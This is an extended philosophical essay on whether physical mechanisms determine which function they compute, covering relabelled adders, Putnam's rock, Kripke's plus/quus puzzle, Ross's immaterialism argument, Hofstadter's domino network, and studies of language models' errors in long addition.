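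Egan seems right about the arm's movements, since an engineer could predict them all by tracing the wires. But this doesn't quite settle which logical function the gate computes. We can describe the arm as moving only if both one sensor and the other are touched, or as staying still if one or the other is untouched, and the second description uses "or". Shagrir makes a similar point about grouping. Suppose a gate's high output moves an arm a long way and its medium output moves it a little. Whether the medium output should be grouped with the high one then depends on whether a small movement counts as a movement.

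Piccinini can appeal to goals here. On his definition, which Fuentes quotes, a function is a causal role that regularly contributes to a goal of organisms. If the arm is there to grasp food, it performs its function when it moves and not when it stays still. Even an adder on a workbench can be correct or incorrect by this standard, because the function belongs to the type of device and a single specimen can fail to perform it. In Marr's shop, goals clearly favour the first labelling, because under the second the adder makes 0 + 0 equal 1, and a till that used it would charge a penny to a customer who bought nothing.

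But a circuit's goal doesn't always determine which function it computes. Suppose the coin box's adder drives a shutter that closes the slot when the box is about to overflow. The shutter works equally well whether the circuit is adding coins or keeping track of spaces. It's hard to see what further fact about the circuit's function could determine which one it is doing, or why there would have to be such a fact.

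Shagrir presents Piccinini with a dilemma. If function and content always pick out the same automaton, then appealing to function only explains what content is, and content still matters. If they sometimes pick out different automata, we should use the one picked out by content when we are explaining something that involves content. Suppose M and H mean "orange" and L means "apple", but only H moves the arm. Explaining how the device classifies fruit requires grouping M with H, even though the arm's movements suggest grouping M with L.

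Neither half is decisive. If function always agrees with content, the dispute is largely about whether to call certain facts about function "content". In the fruit example, a defender of Piccinini can ask why M means "orange" when the arm responds to it exactly as it responds to "apple". Shagrir could answer that M appears when oranges do, but Piccinini could count that as another causal connection with the surroundings.

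### Dewhurst's physical answer

Dewhurst agrees with Sprevak and Shagrir that a gate's physical structure doesn't determine which logical function it performs, but he thinks it still determines which computation the gate performs. Sprevak's gate puts out 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts, and its mirror image puts out 0 volts only when both are at 0. Nobody can tell from the voltages which gate is "and" and which is "or". The gates still behave differently, because when one input is at 0 volts and the other is at 5, the first puts out 0 volts and the second puts out 5. Dewhurst thinks this difference is enough to identify a computation, and that logic and arithmetic come in only when someone assigns values to the voltages.

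He also has a reason for wanting to keep content out. Many philosophers hope that computation will help explain how brain states come to mean anything. If a state's content had to be fixed before anyone could say what the brain was computing, the explanation would risk being circular.

This account of the relabelled adder is attractive because nothing inside the circuit changes when the labels do, so there is one computation with two uses. Its serious drawback is that the computation is then neither *x* + *y* nor *x* + *y* + 1. Dewhurst can say that the mechanism determines what is computed only because he no longer counts addition as something a mechanism computes.

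Dewhurst also accepts the surprising result that an ordinary adder and one built from three-level gates perform different computations, even when people use both to add, because one distinguishes voltages that the other doesn't. He prefers to say that they run the same algorithm on different computational structures. Taken to an extreme, his argument would make every physical difference a computational one, which he calls a serious issue. He suggests that experts could decide which differences matter, as they do when they describe hearts, no two of which are exactly alike.

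Shagrir replies that if each device has only its one full physical structure, two devices with different structures share no computational property for experts to call relevant. If devices also have simpler structures, such as "and", an investigator can pick one to explain a particular task, which was a premise of Shagrir's own argument. He adds that scientists do explain capacities this way. They say that a circuit adds because it implements "and" and ⊕, and they would say so of both two-level and three-level circuits. This is good evidence about how scientists use the word "computation", though Dewhurst could keep his narrower notion for engineering purposes.

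The philosopher Andre Curtis-Trudel argues that a physical system has just one computational identity relative to a fixed labelling scheme. On his view, machines do compute addition, but only relative to such a scheme. The adder computes *x* + *y* relative to one scheme and *x* + *y* + 1 relative to the other, much as a passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track. This describes engineering practice well, but leaves open which scheme, if any, applies to a brain that nobody has labelled.

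### The same program in two societies

The philosopher Michael Rescorla argued in *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013) that to carry out some programs, a machine needs states with the right meanings as well as the right causal pattern. He holds this only for programs with instructions that involve meaning, and doesn't claim that all computation does.

In his example, as Miłkowski retells it, two societies run the same Scheme program, but one writes numbers in base ten and the other in base thirteen. The program computes the greatest common divisor of 115 and 20, and both machines print 5, which is correct in base ten. In base thirteen, "115" means 169 + 13 + 5 = 187 and "20" means 26, and 5 divides neither. If the instruction is to find a common divisor of two numbers, the first machine follows it and the second doesn't, although both do the same thing with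 the same marks.

The two societies' answers also differ for addition, but only when there is something to carry. Both can accept 115 + 20 = 135, which needs no carrying. For 68 + 57, the machine prints 125, but the base-thirteen answer is C2, where C is the digit for twelve.

Miłkowski objected that the base-thirteen society has misunderstood Scheme. The language's official definition gives decimal numerals ten digits, three fewer than base thirteen needs, and programmers test new versions of a language by checking that they give the specified answers. Rescorla then suggested base eight, which needs no extra digits. A society that uses it would read "100" as 64. Miłkowski agreed that this example makes the deeper point that nothing about the numeral "100" determines which number it stands for.

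However, an investigator can learn much more from the machine's behaviour than from a single numeral. Asked for 7 + 1, the machine prints 8, which isn't a digit in base eight. As long as the digits keep their usual values and places, the way the machine carries fits only base ten. The relabelled adder is different, because no possible test can rule out its swapped labels. Rescorla's example shows that a society can give a machine's marks meanings on which the machine gets its sums wrong, and that looking only inside the machine won't reveal whether the society has done so. It doesn't show that the causal pattern leaves the base undetermined.

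Miłkowski concludes that we don't have to choose between causal and semantic accounts. The social use that helps fix what a mechanism is for may itself involve meaning. Content then helps specify what the mechanism does, and the causal account explains how it does it. His example is brief sequences of activity in the rat hippocampus, which researchers describe as encoding paths through space. Researchers can tell from that description what kind of mechanism to look for.

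He also points out that without information about how a gate is used, the semantic account is no better than its rival for determining whether the gate computes "and" or "or". An investigator might guess from the gates it is usually wired to, or from a device that responds only when two receptors are active, but each clue can be interpreted another way. His proposal is a sensible way to do research, but it is less helpful as an answer to Shagrir and Piccinini, who both accept that the surroundings matter and disagree about whether the relevant facts are about meaning.

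### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

So far each circuit has had a few competing descriptions, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any physical object implements every finite automaton, which is an abstract machine with a limited number of states. If he was right, a rock adds too, and we learn nothing about a circuit when we are told that it adds.

His construction starts with an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and goes through the sequence ABABABA in seven minutes. A rock warms, cools and wears away, so its exact physical state is never the same twice. He calls its states in those seven minutes r1 to r7, and defines "A" as being in r1, r3, r5 or r7, and "B" as being in r2, r4 or r6. Under these definitions, the rock goes through ABABABA. Physical law takes it from r1 to r2, from r2 to r3 and so on, so one can even say that each A state caused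 the next B state. Different definitions would match the rock to a different automaton. We could make the rock add 6 and 7 by calling its state at noon "6 and 7" and its state a minute later "13".

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle made a similar argument about the wall behind him. He said the wall was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that something computes only because an observer treats it as computing, and that computation is not a physical feature of anything.

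In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replied to Putnam that a physical system implements an automaton only if it would follow the automaton's rules from any state, including those it never enters. If someone had set the adder's wires to 1 and 1, it would have produced 00010. Putnam's definitions cover only the rock's actual history. They include no state for "1 and 1", so they don't specify what the rock would have done with that input.

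This requirement is not quite enough. Chalmers showed that Putnam's argument can be strengthened by adding a clock and a dial. The clock keeps entering new states, and each position of the dial starts a different possible history. With enough states and histories, a suitable list of definitions can also cover the unused states of a simple automaton. Chalmers therefore also required the physical system's components to match the automaton's. An adder's overall state consists of the states of its wires, so an implementation needs a separate physical part for each wire, and each part has to respond to the others as the rules require. There is no reason to expect one piece of an ordinary rock to go into a "high" state exactly when at least two of three other pieces do, for all eight combinations of those three pieces' states.

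Putnam's rock also has the fault that Cummins called cheating, since whoever writes "13" next to the rock's later state has already done the sum. The LessWrong post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* objects to these arguments on grounds of computational complexity, which concerns how much work a calculation takes. A rule for labelling the adder is short, and it stays the same for all 256 pairs of inputs. (A similar worry arises for neural networks when researchers put no limit on how they match activations to the steps of an algorithm.)

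As Miłkowski notes, Chalmers accepts that a rock meets his conditions for implementing a trivial computation. Although Miłkowski and Piccinini deny that it computes at all, because computing isn't a rock's function, the rock doesn't add on any of these views.

Both labellings of the adder pass Chalmers's test, so the circuit implements both functions. Swapping high and low relabels each wire separately, so every part of the automaton still has its own physical part. The proof that the output is *x* + *y* + 1 covers all 256 pairs of inputs, so the circuit would also respond correctly to pairs it never receives. Shagrir makes the same point about his three-level gates. He notes that, unlike Putnam's definitions, his groupings put neighbouring voltages together, much as engineers do in ordinary digital circuits.

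According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and isn't alarmed by this. He has little reason to be alarmed if having a mind depends on causal organization, because swapping the labels doesn't change that organization. For the same reason, the adder's causal organization doesn't determine whether it computes *x* + *y* or *x* + *y* + 1.

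## Kripke's quus and whether finite machinery can determine addition

If everyone agrees that high means 1, the four-bit adder gives the right sum for all 256 pairs of inputs it can receive. But addition covers infinitely many pairs, and no person or machine will ever work out more than a finite number of them. In his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Kripke used this gap to ask what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". He called the puzzle "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*), and scholars still dispute whether Wittgenstein would have recognized the puzzle.

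Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. Perhaps, he suggests, she has always meant a different function, quus:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All her past sums involved numbers below 57, where plus and quus agree, so her past answers fit both equally well. If she had added larger numbers, the sceptic would have picked a larger threshold.

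The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that the speaker remembers her past perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that he gives her access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that might bear on what she meant, and asks which of them rules out her having meant quus. If she can't find one even then, he concludes that there isn't one. The same reasoning applies to what she means now, and to every other word. Kripke thought the suggestion that she meant quus was crazy, but he also thought that if it is false, some fact must make it false.

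She might reply that she learned addition from a rule, not a list of examples. The rule might be to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. But she has only counted a finite number of heaps, so perhaps by "count" she meant "quount". Quounting is the same as counting unless the heap was made by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5. She could define "count" with further rules, but the sceptic can reinterpret those too.

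### Dispositions and machines

A more promising idea is that she meant plus because of what she was disposed to say. Nobody had asked her for 68 + 57 before, but if someone had, she would have said 125. That disposition rules out quus as defined above, but Kripke had three objections to the idea.

Kripke's first objection is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give their sums. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with plus on every pair she is disposed to add and gives 5 for the rest. Kripke's second objection is that she is also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she regularly forgets to carry in long sums. If her dispositions determine which function she means, then she means some odd function for which those answers are right, and she can never be wrong.

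Finally, a disposition is a fact about what she would say, whereas meaning plus is supposed to settle what she ought to say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers accept that meaning divides answers into correct and incorrect ones, but many deny that it also creates obligations. The objection about mistakes needs only the distinction between correct and incorrect answers, so it does not depend on Kripke being right about obligations.

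Perhaps, then, she is like an adding machine, and the machine's construction settles which function it computes. Kripke attacked this idea in a long footnote and in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs the lecture from a transcript. One difficulty is storage, because a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't multiply every pair of numbers. But Kripke explained in the lecture that such a machine can add every pair. A single full adder can do it if it has a one-bit memory for its carry and someone feeds it the columns one at a time from the right. It needs only two internal states, "carry" and "no carry", however long the numerals are.

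Any real machine also wears out. Burgess invents "nultiplication", which gives the product of numbers below some enormous *N* and zero otherwise, and everything a calculator ever prints may fit both this and multiplication. Kripke argued that whether something is malfunctioning isn't a physical property of it, because it depends on which program the thing is supposed to be running, so we can't settle the matter by saying that the calculator would go on giving products if it never malfunctioned. Burgess considers this the most important point in the lecture. A gate that sticks on the millionth column is a fault in an adder, but the designer of another device might have wanted it to stick. We can ask the designer what a calculator from a shop is supposed to do, but we couldn't if the calculator had fallen from the sky, and Kripke thought brains were in that position.

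*Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner 2012) treats this argument as a corollary of the argument against dispositions. If it is, a good reply to either argument should also work against the other.

### Attempts to find the missing fact

The simplest repair is to ask what the woman would say if she had unlimited time and memory. Kripke answered that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would say. If we stipulate that the larger brain would let her carry out her original intention, we are assuming that she intended to add.

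That seems right about people, but the one-cell adder needs much less idealization because it can add longer numerals with the same parts by processing more columns. The argument about cancelling carries shows that as long as the cell behaves according to its truth table, its output is the sum, however long the numerals are. This claim depends on how the voltages behave under an agreed labelling, not on what the cell is supposed to do. A device that computed Kripke's original quus would need extra parts to compare each input with 57 and to force the output to 5, and an engineer could look for them. Stabler, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function can meet Kripke's objection without circularity.

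The sceptic can still offer a rival description. If the cell obeys its table for the first 10⁴⁰ columns and then sticks, its output fits a quus-like function. This is also true, and a real cell will fail long before it has handled that many columns. The original description seems better because it has the cell respond to the same voltages in the same way throughout, while the rival adds a late change that has no basis in the wiring. But that is a judgement about which description is simpler or more natural.

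The philosopher David Lewis made naturalness part of the answer, holding that some properties mark real similarities and others don't. Being green is more natural than being "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined, roughly, as green before a certain date and blue afterwards. On Lewis's view, people mean whichever candidate best combines naturalness with fit to their use of the word, so the woman means plus. Kripke had rejected an appeal to simplicity because simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact about which is true. This objection doesn't apply to Lewis's view, on which naturalness is part of what *makes* it a fact that she means plus.

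His view needs naturalness to be independent of language, because someone who grew up with quus could define plus as "quus, except for large numbers" and would think ours was the gerrymandered function. A machine needs extra parts to compute quus, which gives a rough physical measure of the difference in naturalness, but it is harder to say what makes one abstract function more natural than another. Naturalness also does little to help with the relabelled adder, since *x* + *y* + 1 is hardly less natural than *x* + *y*.

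The philosopher Ruth Millikan appealed instead to history, defining the function of a biological mechanism as whatever its ancestors did that helps explain why it exists now. On her account, what a state represents depends on the conditions that allowed the mechanisms using such states to perform their functions. Her 1990 paper on Kripke's puzzle discusses male hoverflies, which intercept females in flight. The male turns through an angle that depends on how fast the female's image is moving across his eye. His ancestors' turns fit this rule, but they also fit a "quoverfly" rule that differs only at speeds no male has ever encountered. Millikan argued that only the first rule explains why these males caught females and left offspring, because the exception in the second never affected whether they succeeded. A male who turns through the wrong angle has therefore made a mistake, although nobody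 designed him and he has never thought of a rule.

Burgess denies that evolution can provide this kind of standard. He says natural selection has no intentions, so pumping blood is what a heart does, not what it is for. But Millikan's account relies on a difference between the effects that explain why there are hearts, such as pumping, and those that don't, such as making noise. That difference doesn't depend on intentions, and it exists whether or not we call it purpose.

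A more serious problem is that selection may not be precise enough. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, borrows an example from Putnam about a state in a dog's brain that helped its ancestors get meat. A vegetable protein with the same taste, smell and nutrition would have served them equally well, so it's unclear whether the state represents meat or just food of a certain kind. Selection is even less likely to have favoured exact addition, since presumably no one's ancestors had more children because they could add 68 and 57. Millikan extended her account to learning, which helps, because teachers correct pupils who forget to carry. But no teacher has ever corrected a sum too long for anyone to attempt. To exclude an exception that applies only to such sums, Millikan has to say that a good explanation leaves out clauses that explain nothing.

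Her answer and Lewis's therefore depend on similar assumptions. This seems reasonable, since physicists assume the same thing whenever they state a law that covers unobserved cases. A sceptic who wants a fact independent of our standards of explanation will not accept it, but it isn't clear that anything could satisfy him.

Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, describes when people are entitled to say that someone means addition, instead of looking for a fact that makes it true. A teacher says it of a child whose answers agree often enough with the teacher's own, and corrects a child who answers 5 to 68 + 57. This describes classrooms well, and it also fits calculators, since people would consider one that printed 5 defective.

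Wright (1984) objected that the community is no better able than the lone speaker to establish objective meaning, since it too has worked out only a finite number of sums. Kripke could agree, since he wasn't offering the community's habits as the missing fact that determines meaning. But then it's hard to say what would make an answer wrong if everyone accepted it, for instance because they had all made the same slip in a very long sum. Searle added that the sceptic could ask whether by "agreement" people mean agreement or "quagreement".

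### Ross's argument that thought is not physical

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, drew a very different conclusion from quus. His argument, in the form that Feser and his critic Peter Dillard both discuss, is:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

"Formal thinking" includes adding, squaring and drawing logical inferences. Ross thought such an act has a definite form even if it happens only once. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that, barring mistakes, would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. Someone who reasons validly is using a form that would never lead from truths to a falsehood, whatever the subject. A process that was indeterminate between a valid form and an invalid one wouldn't be valid reasoning.

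To support the second premise, Ross used functions that differ only in cases no machine will ever reach, such as one that gives *x* + *y* for the next 10⁴⁰ years and *x* + *y* + 1 after that. Even an infinite series of outputs wouldn't settle which function a machine computes, because two functions can agree on all even numbers and differ on odd ones. Kripke's sceptic would say there is no fact about which function it computes. Ross said it computes none of them and adds only "the way puppets walk", because a process must exclude every incompatible function to realize addition.

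Ross thought that if people too were only simulating addition, we would have to give up logic and mathematics. He also thought that nobody could state this view coherently, because denying that anyone really adds requires a definite idea of what adding would be, and having that idea is itself a determinate thought. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) starts from a premise like Ross's second one, that nothing physical can follow a mathematical rule by its physical properties alone, and uses it to argue against a naturalistic account of mathematical knowledge.

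Ross's point about self-defeat has some force against people who say that no thought is ever determinate, but it doesn't support the second premise. A materialist can agree that people determinately add, and take this as evidence that Lewis, Millikan or someone else has found physical facts sufficient for this. Ross's requirement that a process exclude every rival is also disputable. On Chalmers's account of implementation, for example, one circuit can implement several computations.

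### The exchange between Feser and Dillard

Most of the debate has been about the second premise. Dillard (2011), in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, raised objections that Feser set out and answered two years later. One was that an "and" gate and an "or" gate differ physically in a determinate way. Feser replied that we can't tell from a circuit's physics whether it is a working "and" gate or a broken gate of some other kind, since that depends on what its designer intended. Both are partly right. The two gates do respond differently to the same voltages, but which one counts as the "and" gate depends on how the voltages are labelled, and whether a gate is broken depends on a standard for how it should work.

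Dillard also suggested that Ross had confused what the evidence shows with what the facts are. A person might be adding even if nobody could tell that from the physical facts. Feser answered that Kripke and Ross both meant their claims to be about the facts themselves, and that Kripke said even an omniscient God couldn't find a fact that settled the matter. Feser reports their meaning accurately, but Dillard was asking whether their arguments establish those claims.

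He returned to this point in 2014 with an example from biology. In mitosis, a cell divides into two cells with the same chromosomes. "Schmitosis" is like mitosis for some enormous number of divisions, and then produces cells with different chromosomes. Every division so far fits both descriptions, yet hardly anyone would conclude that there is no fact about which process cells undergo, or that mitosis isn't physical. Feser (2017) replied in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* that the cases aren't parallel, because mitosis has no meaning and Ross's argument is about meaning.

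Feser's reply about meaning is hard to reconcile with Ross's own paper. Ross applied his argument to falling bodies, which have no meaning either, and said that a falling body satisfies some rival function just as well as the usual law. He accepted that nature contains definite structures, such as benzene rings, provided their description includes the kind of matter involved. Mitosis could be definite in that way. But then a materialist can ask why the process in a brain that adds couldn't be definite in the same way, and Feser's reply doesn't answer that.

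The philosopher Brian Leftow proposed that the brain and its surroundings together might determine what a thought is about, even if the brain alone doesn't. Feser thought this only makes the machine bigger, because we could treat the whole physical universe as one device and still ask whether its next output was a sum or a malfunction in something that quadds. His objection works against an appeal to a list of outputs, but Millikan appealed to the history that explains why a mechanism exists, and adding that history does more than make the machine bigger.

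Dillard argued against the first premise that one could accept Kripke's sceptical solution, or a similar idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine. On Quine's view, people count as meaning the same thing if what they say doesn't produce "bizarreness reactions" such as blank stares. Feser pointed out that valid arguments often puzzle beginners in logic, while some invalid ones get nods of approval. A stare also needs interpretation as much as a word does. These are good reasons not to define valid reasoning by stares. Dillard also argued that whether a sentence in a formal language follows from others has nothing to do with anyone's thoughts, so logic would survive even if thoughts were indeterminate. Feser agreed that the logical facts might survive, but said that nobody's reasoning would ever determinately conform to them.

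Feser also had to explain why quus doesn't threaten his own view, since Kripke applied it to mental life as well as to behaviour. He argued that it works only on signs that could have had a different meaning. A mental image of the word "plus" is such a sign, but a concept has no nature apart from what it is about, so it could not have meant something else. Kripke had called a primitive state of this kind mysterious, and Feser replied that a mystery is better than a contradiction.

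The philosopher Robert Pasnau had criticized a similar argument in Thomas Aquinas for inferring what a thought is like from what it is about. A thought about a red car, for example, isn't red. Feser answered that in Ross's argument the thinking itself is determinate, as well as its object. If he is right, Ross doesn't commit the fallacy, but the whole argument then depends on there being acts of thought that can't be separated from their content. Feser offers them as the only alternative to incoherence. That is true only if every physical account fails, which the second premise was meant to show.

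Dillard's last objection was that if thoughts are immaterial, nobody can know what anyone else means. Feser replied, fairly, that materialists also have to explain how we know other minds.

### Sums that language models get wrong

Language models are a real test case for Kripke's objection about mistakes, because they make enough errors in long sums for researchers to study the pattern. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two random numbers of equal length and write just the answer, using 100 pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short program to do the addition, and made errors when it didn't use the program or miscopied the result.

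Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One is misalignment, in which the answer begins as if one number had shifted sideways, for example as if the problem were 680 + 57 instead of 68 + 57. The other is a mistake at a "close carry", a column that adds up to 9 or 10. In 54 + 25 the ones add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 8 in the tens place instead of 7. In 54 + 26 they add up to 10, and a model that fails to carry writes 7 instead of 8. Kripke's 68 + 57 has no close carries, since its columns add up to 15 and, with the carry, 12.

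Bie and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the pattern of carrying errors. If a language model has the same probability *p* of getting each close carry wrong, independently of the others, it gets *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 2%, it would get 15 close carries right about 74% of the time. They selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, set *p* to match each language model's error rate, and counted how many close carries it handled correctly before its first mistake. The predictions often fit the results closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several language models did better than predicted at the last close carry.

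Such a model could be described as adding imperfectly or as computing some other function perfectly. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, some function matches all its answers, including the mistakes. But the only obvious ways to specify that function are to list the answers or to say "the sum, except where the model slips". The second description predicts much more than the list. The slips are mostly off by one in a single digit, and they cluster at close carries, where a difference of one in a column determines whether there is a carry. Defining a close carry also requires the correct column total. "Adds, with occasional slips" is therefore the better description, much as "4 too low" was the best description of the adder with the wrong gate.

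Misalignment supports the same conclusion, though less directly. GPT-5 receives long numerals in groups of three digits, starting from the left, and it was more accurate when their length was a multiple of three. The sum of two numbers doesn't depend on how their digits are grouped, so these errors probably arise in handling the numerals. Similarly, a person who copies a number into the wrong columns and then adds correctly has still done addition, but on the wrong numbers.

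None of this shows that the models use the method children learn at school. They write the leftmost digit of the answer first, while long addition starts from the right, and researchers disagree about how the models compute the answer. The pattern of apparent slips also doesn't show by itself that they are mistakes. We need a standard to judge that, and the obvious sources are the people who ask for sums and the training that rewarded correct ones. Training can set the standard as selection does for Millikan, but it has the same limitation, since it never tested sums longer than any in the data.

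The newest models in this study date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so these error rates are probably out of date.

### Turning the puzzle into a test

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (October 2026), Barman, Naim and Asher compare a language model's training data to the woman's past sums. They argue that success on any finite test doesn't show that a model has learned the rule for further cases. They consider the reply that training gives a model general dispositions and ask, as Kripke did, what makes these dispositions to compute plus rather than quus. They also think Kripke's appeal to a community fits models less well than people, because other speakers go on correcting a person, while a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgements.

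In one set of experiments, researchers trained fairly small models on sums up to a certain length, then tested them on slightly longer ones. Some models got help, either numerical information added to the ordinary text or markers showing which column each digit belongs to.

| Model and longest numbers in training | Help | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
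| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | None | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Numerical information | 99% | 73% | 10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Column markers | 92% | 73% | 34% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | None | 99% | 14% | 2% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Numerical information | 99% | 34% | 8% |

The plus/quus problem doesn't predict this collapse, although Barman and colleagues say it does. The sceptic's argument would apply equally to a model that added numbers of every length correctly, since he could always put the threshold beyond the longest sum anyone had tried. Lucie-7B did behave somewhat like quus, however. It gave sums up to the threshold where its training stopped, and mostly something else beyond it. "It adds numbers of up to 30 digits" therefore describes the model better than "it adds".

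The column markers contain no instructions for carrying, yet they raised Qwen's accuracy on the longest sums from 0% to 34%, so part of the collapse evidently came from trouble keeping track of columns. According to the paper, longer sums test two abilities at once, representing a longer numeral and carrying out the procedure on it.

In another test, the researchers gave models an explicit procedure, which was to add the last digits and the carry, write down a digit, remove the last digits and repeat. The models had to report every step as well as the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but gave a correct set of steps for only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers, its accuracy fell to 39%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 82% to zero over the same range. Both models have public weights and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

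The 66 correct sums without correct steps are evidence that Qwen3-32B often failed to follow the procedure it was given, but not that it failed to add. A person who already knows how to add might also get the right answer while making mistakes in someone else's method. Addition is a function that many procedures compute, so a test of one procedure can't settle whether a system computes the function another way.

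## Hofstadter's dominoes and Dennett's black boxes, where every step is known

Nobody yet knows every step by which a large language model arrives at a sum, so some of the doubt about what it computes may come only from not knowing how it works. In Hofstadter's and Dennett's thought experiments, an observer can trace every physical event and still seems to lack an explanation.

### The domino that never falls

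The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), imagines a network of spring-loaded dominoes. Each one stands up again shortly after its neighbour knocks it over. Chains of them can branch, join and loop, so with careful timing they can do what a computer does. This network tests whether a number is prime, meaning greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes end to end in a reserved stretch and tips over the network's first domino. Loops then test for divisibility by 2, by 3 and so on. If one finds a divisor, a signal runs down a "divisor stretch". An observer who doesn't know what the network is for points to a domino in that stretch and asks why it never falls.

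One answer to why the domino never falls is that the domino before it never falls. This is true, but it raises the same question about that domino. Another is that 641 is prime. That answer involves nothing physical, yet Hofstadter thinks it is the best explanation and perhaps the only one.

He leaves the design open, but a simple one shows how a fact about 641 could keep a domino standing. Suppose there is a loop of 2 dominoes, a loop of 3, a loop of 5 and so on, and a signal moves one place round each loop whenever a domino falls in the input row. If a signal is back at its starting point when the row ends, the row has divided into whole laps, and a switch sets off the divisor stretch. For 641, loops of prime length up to 23 are enough, because a number that isn't prime has a prime divisor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 641 is about 25.3. The signals stop here:

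| Dominoes in loop | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places past the start | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 20 |

No signal ends where it began, so the divisor stretch stays up. If the row had eight more dominoes, the signal in the loop of 11 would complete exactly 59 laps and the stretch would fall.

Hofstadter concludes that the primality of 641 plays a causal role, because the most efficient and illuminating explanation depends on it. He adds that this involves no extra force, since ordinary physics accounts for every domino. He compares primality to the temperature of a gas, which engineers treat as a cause of a piston's movement without tracing any molecules. He thinks the same about brains. If someone asks why a neuron never fires while he listens to a piece of music, one can answer either that the neurons feeding into it never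 fire together or that he doesn't like the style of Fats Domino.

The comparison with temperature isn't quite right, because an engineer can heat a gas and watch the piston move, but nobody can make 641 divisible by 11. Someone can only change the row. It is therefore more accurate to say that the stretch stayed up because the row had a prime number of dominoes. Arithmetic is essential to the explanation because it shows why such a row can't end on a whole number of laps, but it isn't an additional physical cause acting on the dominoes.

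### Deutsch and the reality of abstractions

The physicist David Deutsch, who reviewed the book for Physics World in *Going loopy over consciousness*, found the argument about 641 inescapable. He thought it arbitrary to treat explanations in terms of microscopic physics as more fundamental than others. Elsewhere he has used the dominoes to argue that abstractions are real. He holds that if our best explanation of something refers to an entity, we should accept that the entity exists. The best explanation of the standing domino refers to primality, and the theory of prime numbers covers infinitely many numbers. A theory limited to numbers small enough for the network would need arbitrary exceptions and would explain less. Deutsch therefore concludes that numbers exist, though not as physical objects.

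Deutsch complained that Hofstadter disowned his own argument later in the book by saying that a conscious self can't push matter around, because physical law is enough to determine what matter does. Deutsch replied that physical laws don't push anything either. We use them to predict and explain, and they aren't the only things we use for that. He has also noted that the laws of motion for particles include no concept of cause, and that they determine earlier states from later ones just as well as the reverse. So the claim that only particles really cause things relies on an idea that doesn't come from particle physics.

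That is a good reply to the claim that only microscopic events can explain things. The argument that numbers exist is less secure. We can explain what happened to this row by saying that nobody could sort its dominoes into equal groups, apart from one big group or groups of one. This explanation mentions dominoes and groups of dominoes, but no numbers beyond "one". Numbers become hard to avoid when we want a single explanation for rows of every length. Philosophers disagree about whether that is evidence that numbers exist, but how a machine adds doesn't depend on who is right.

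### Does any domino represent a number?

In Hofstadter's network, mathematics can explain the outcome even if no domino stands for anything. The row contains 641 dominoes, so it doesn't need to represent 641. The philosopher Marc Lange gives an example without machinery, in which a mother fails to share 23 whole strawberries equally among her three children because 3 doesn't divide 23. Nobody would say that the strawberries represent 23. The loops in the design above also work by having a certain number of dominoes, as a gear works by having a certain number of teeth. A repairer might find it useful to say that one loop "stands for" 11, but the loop would work the same way if nobody said so.

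The explanation changes when the input is a numeral, because a numeral stands for a number only under a labelling. In flannel jesus's 2024 forum discussion, *Mathematical Truths Causal Relation to What Happens Inside a Computer*, the number 7 goes into the network in binary, and the last domino falls because 7 is prime. The binary numeral for 7 is 111, which is three signals, not seven, and if we swap the labels 0 and 1, the same signals stand for zero. One contributor made a similar point, that "because 7 is prime" requires someone to give the input a meaning, and that only whoever set up the dominoes can do so.

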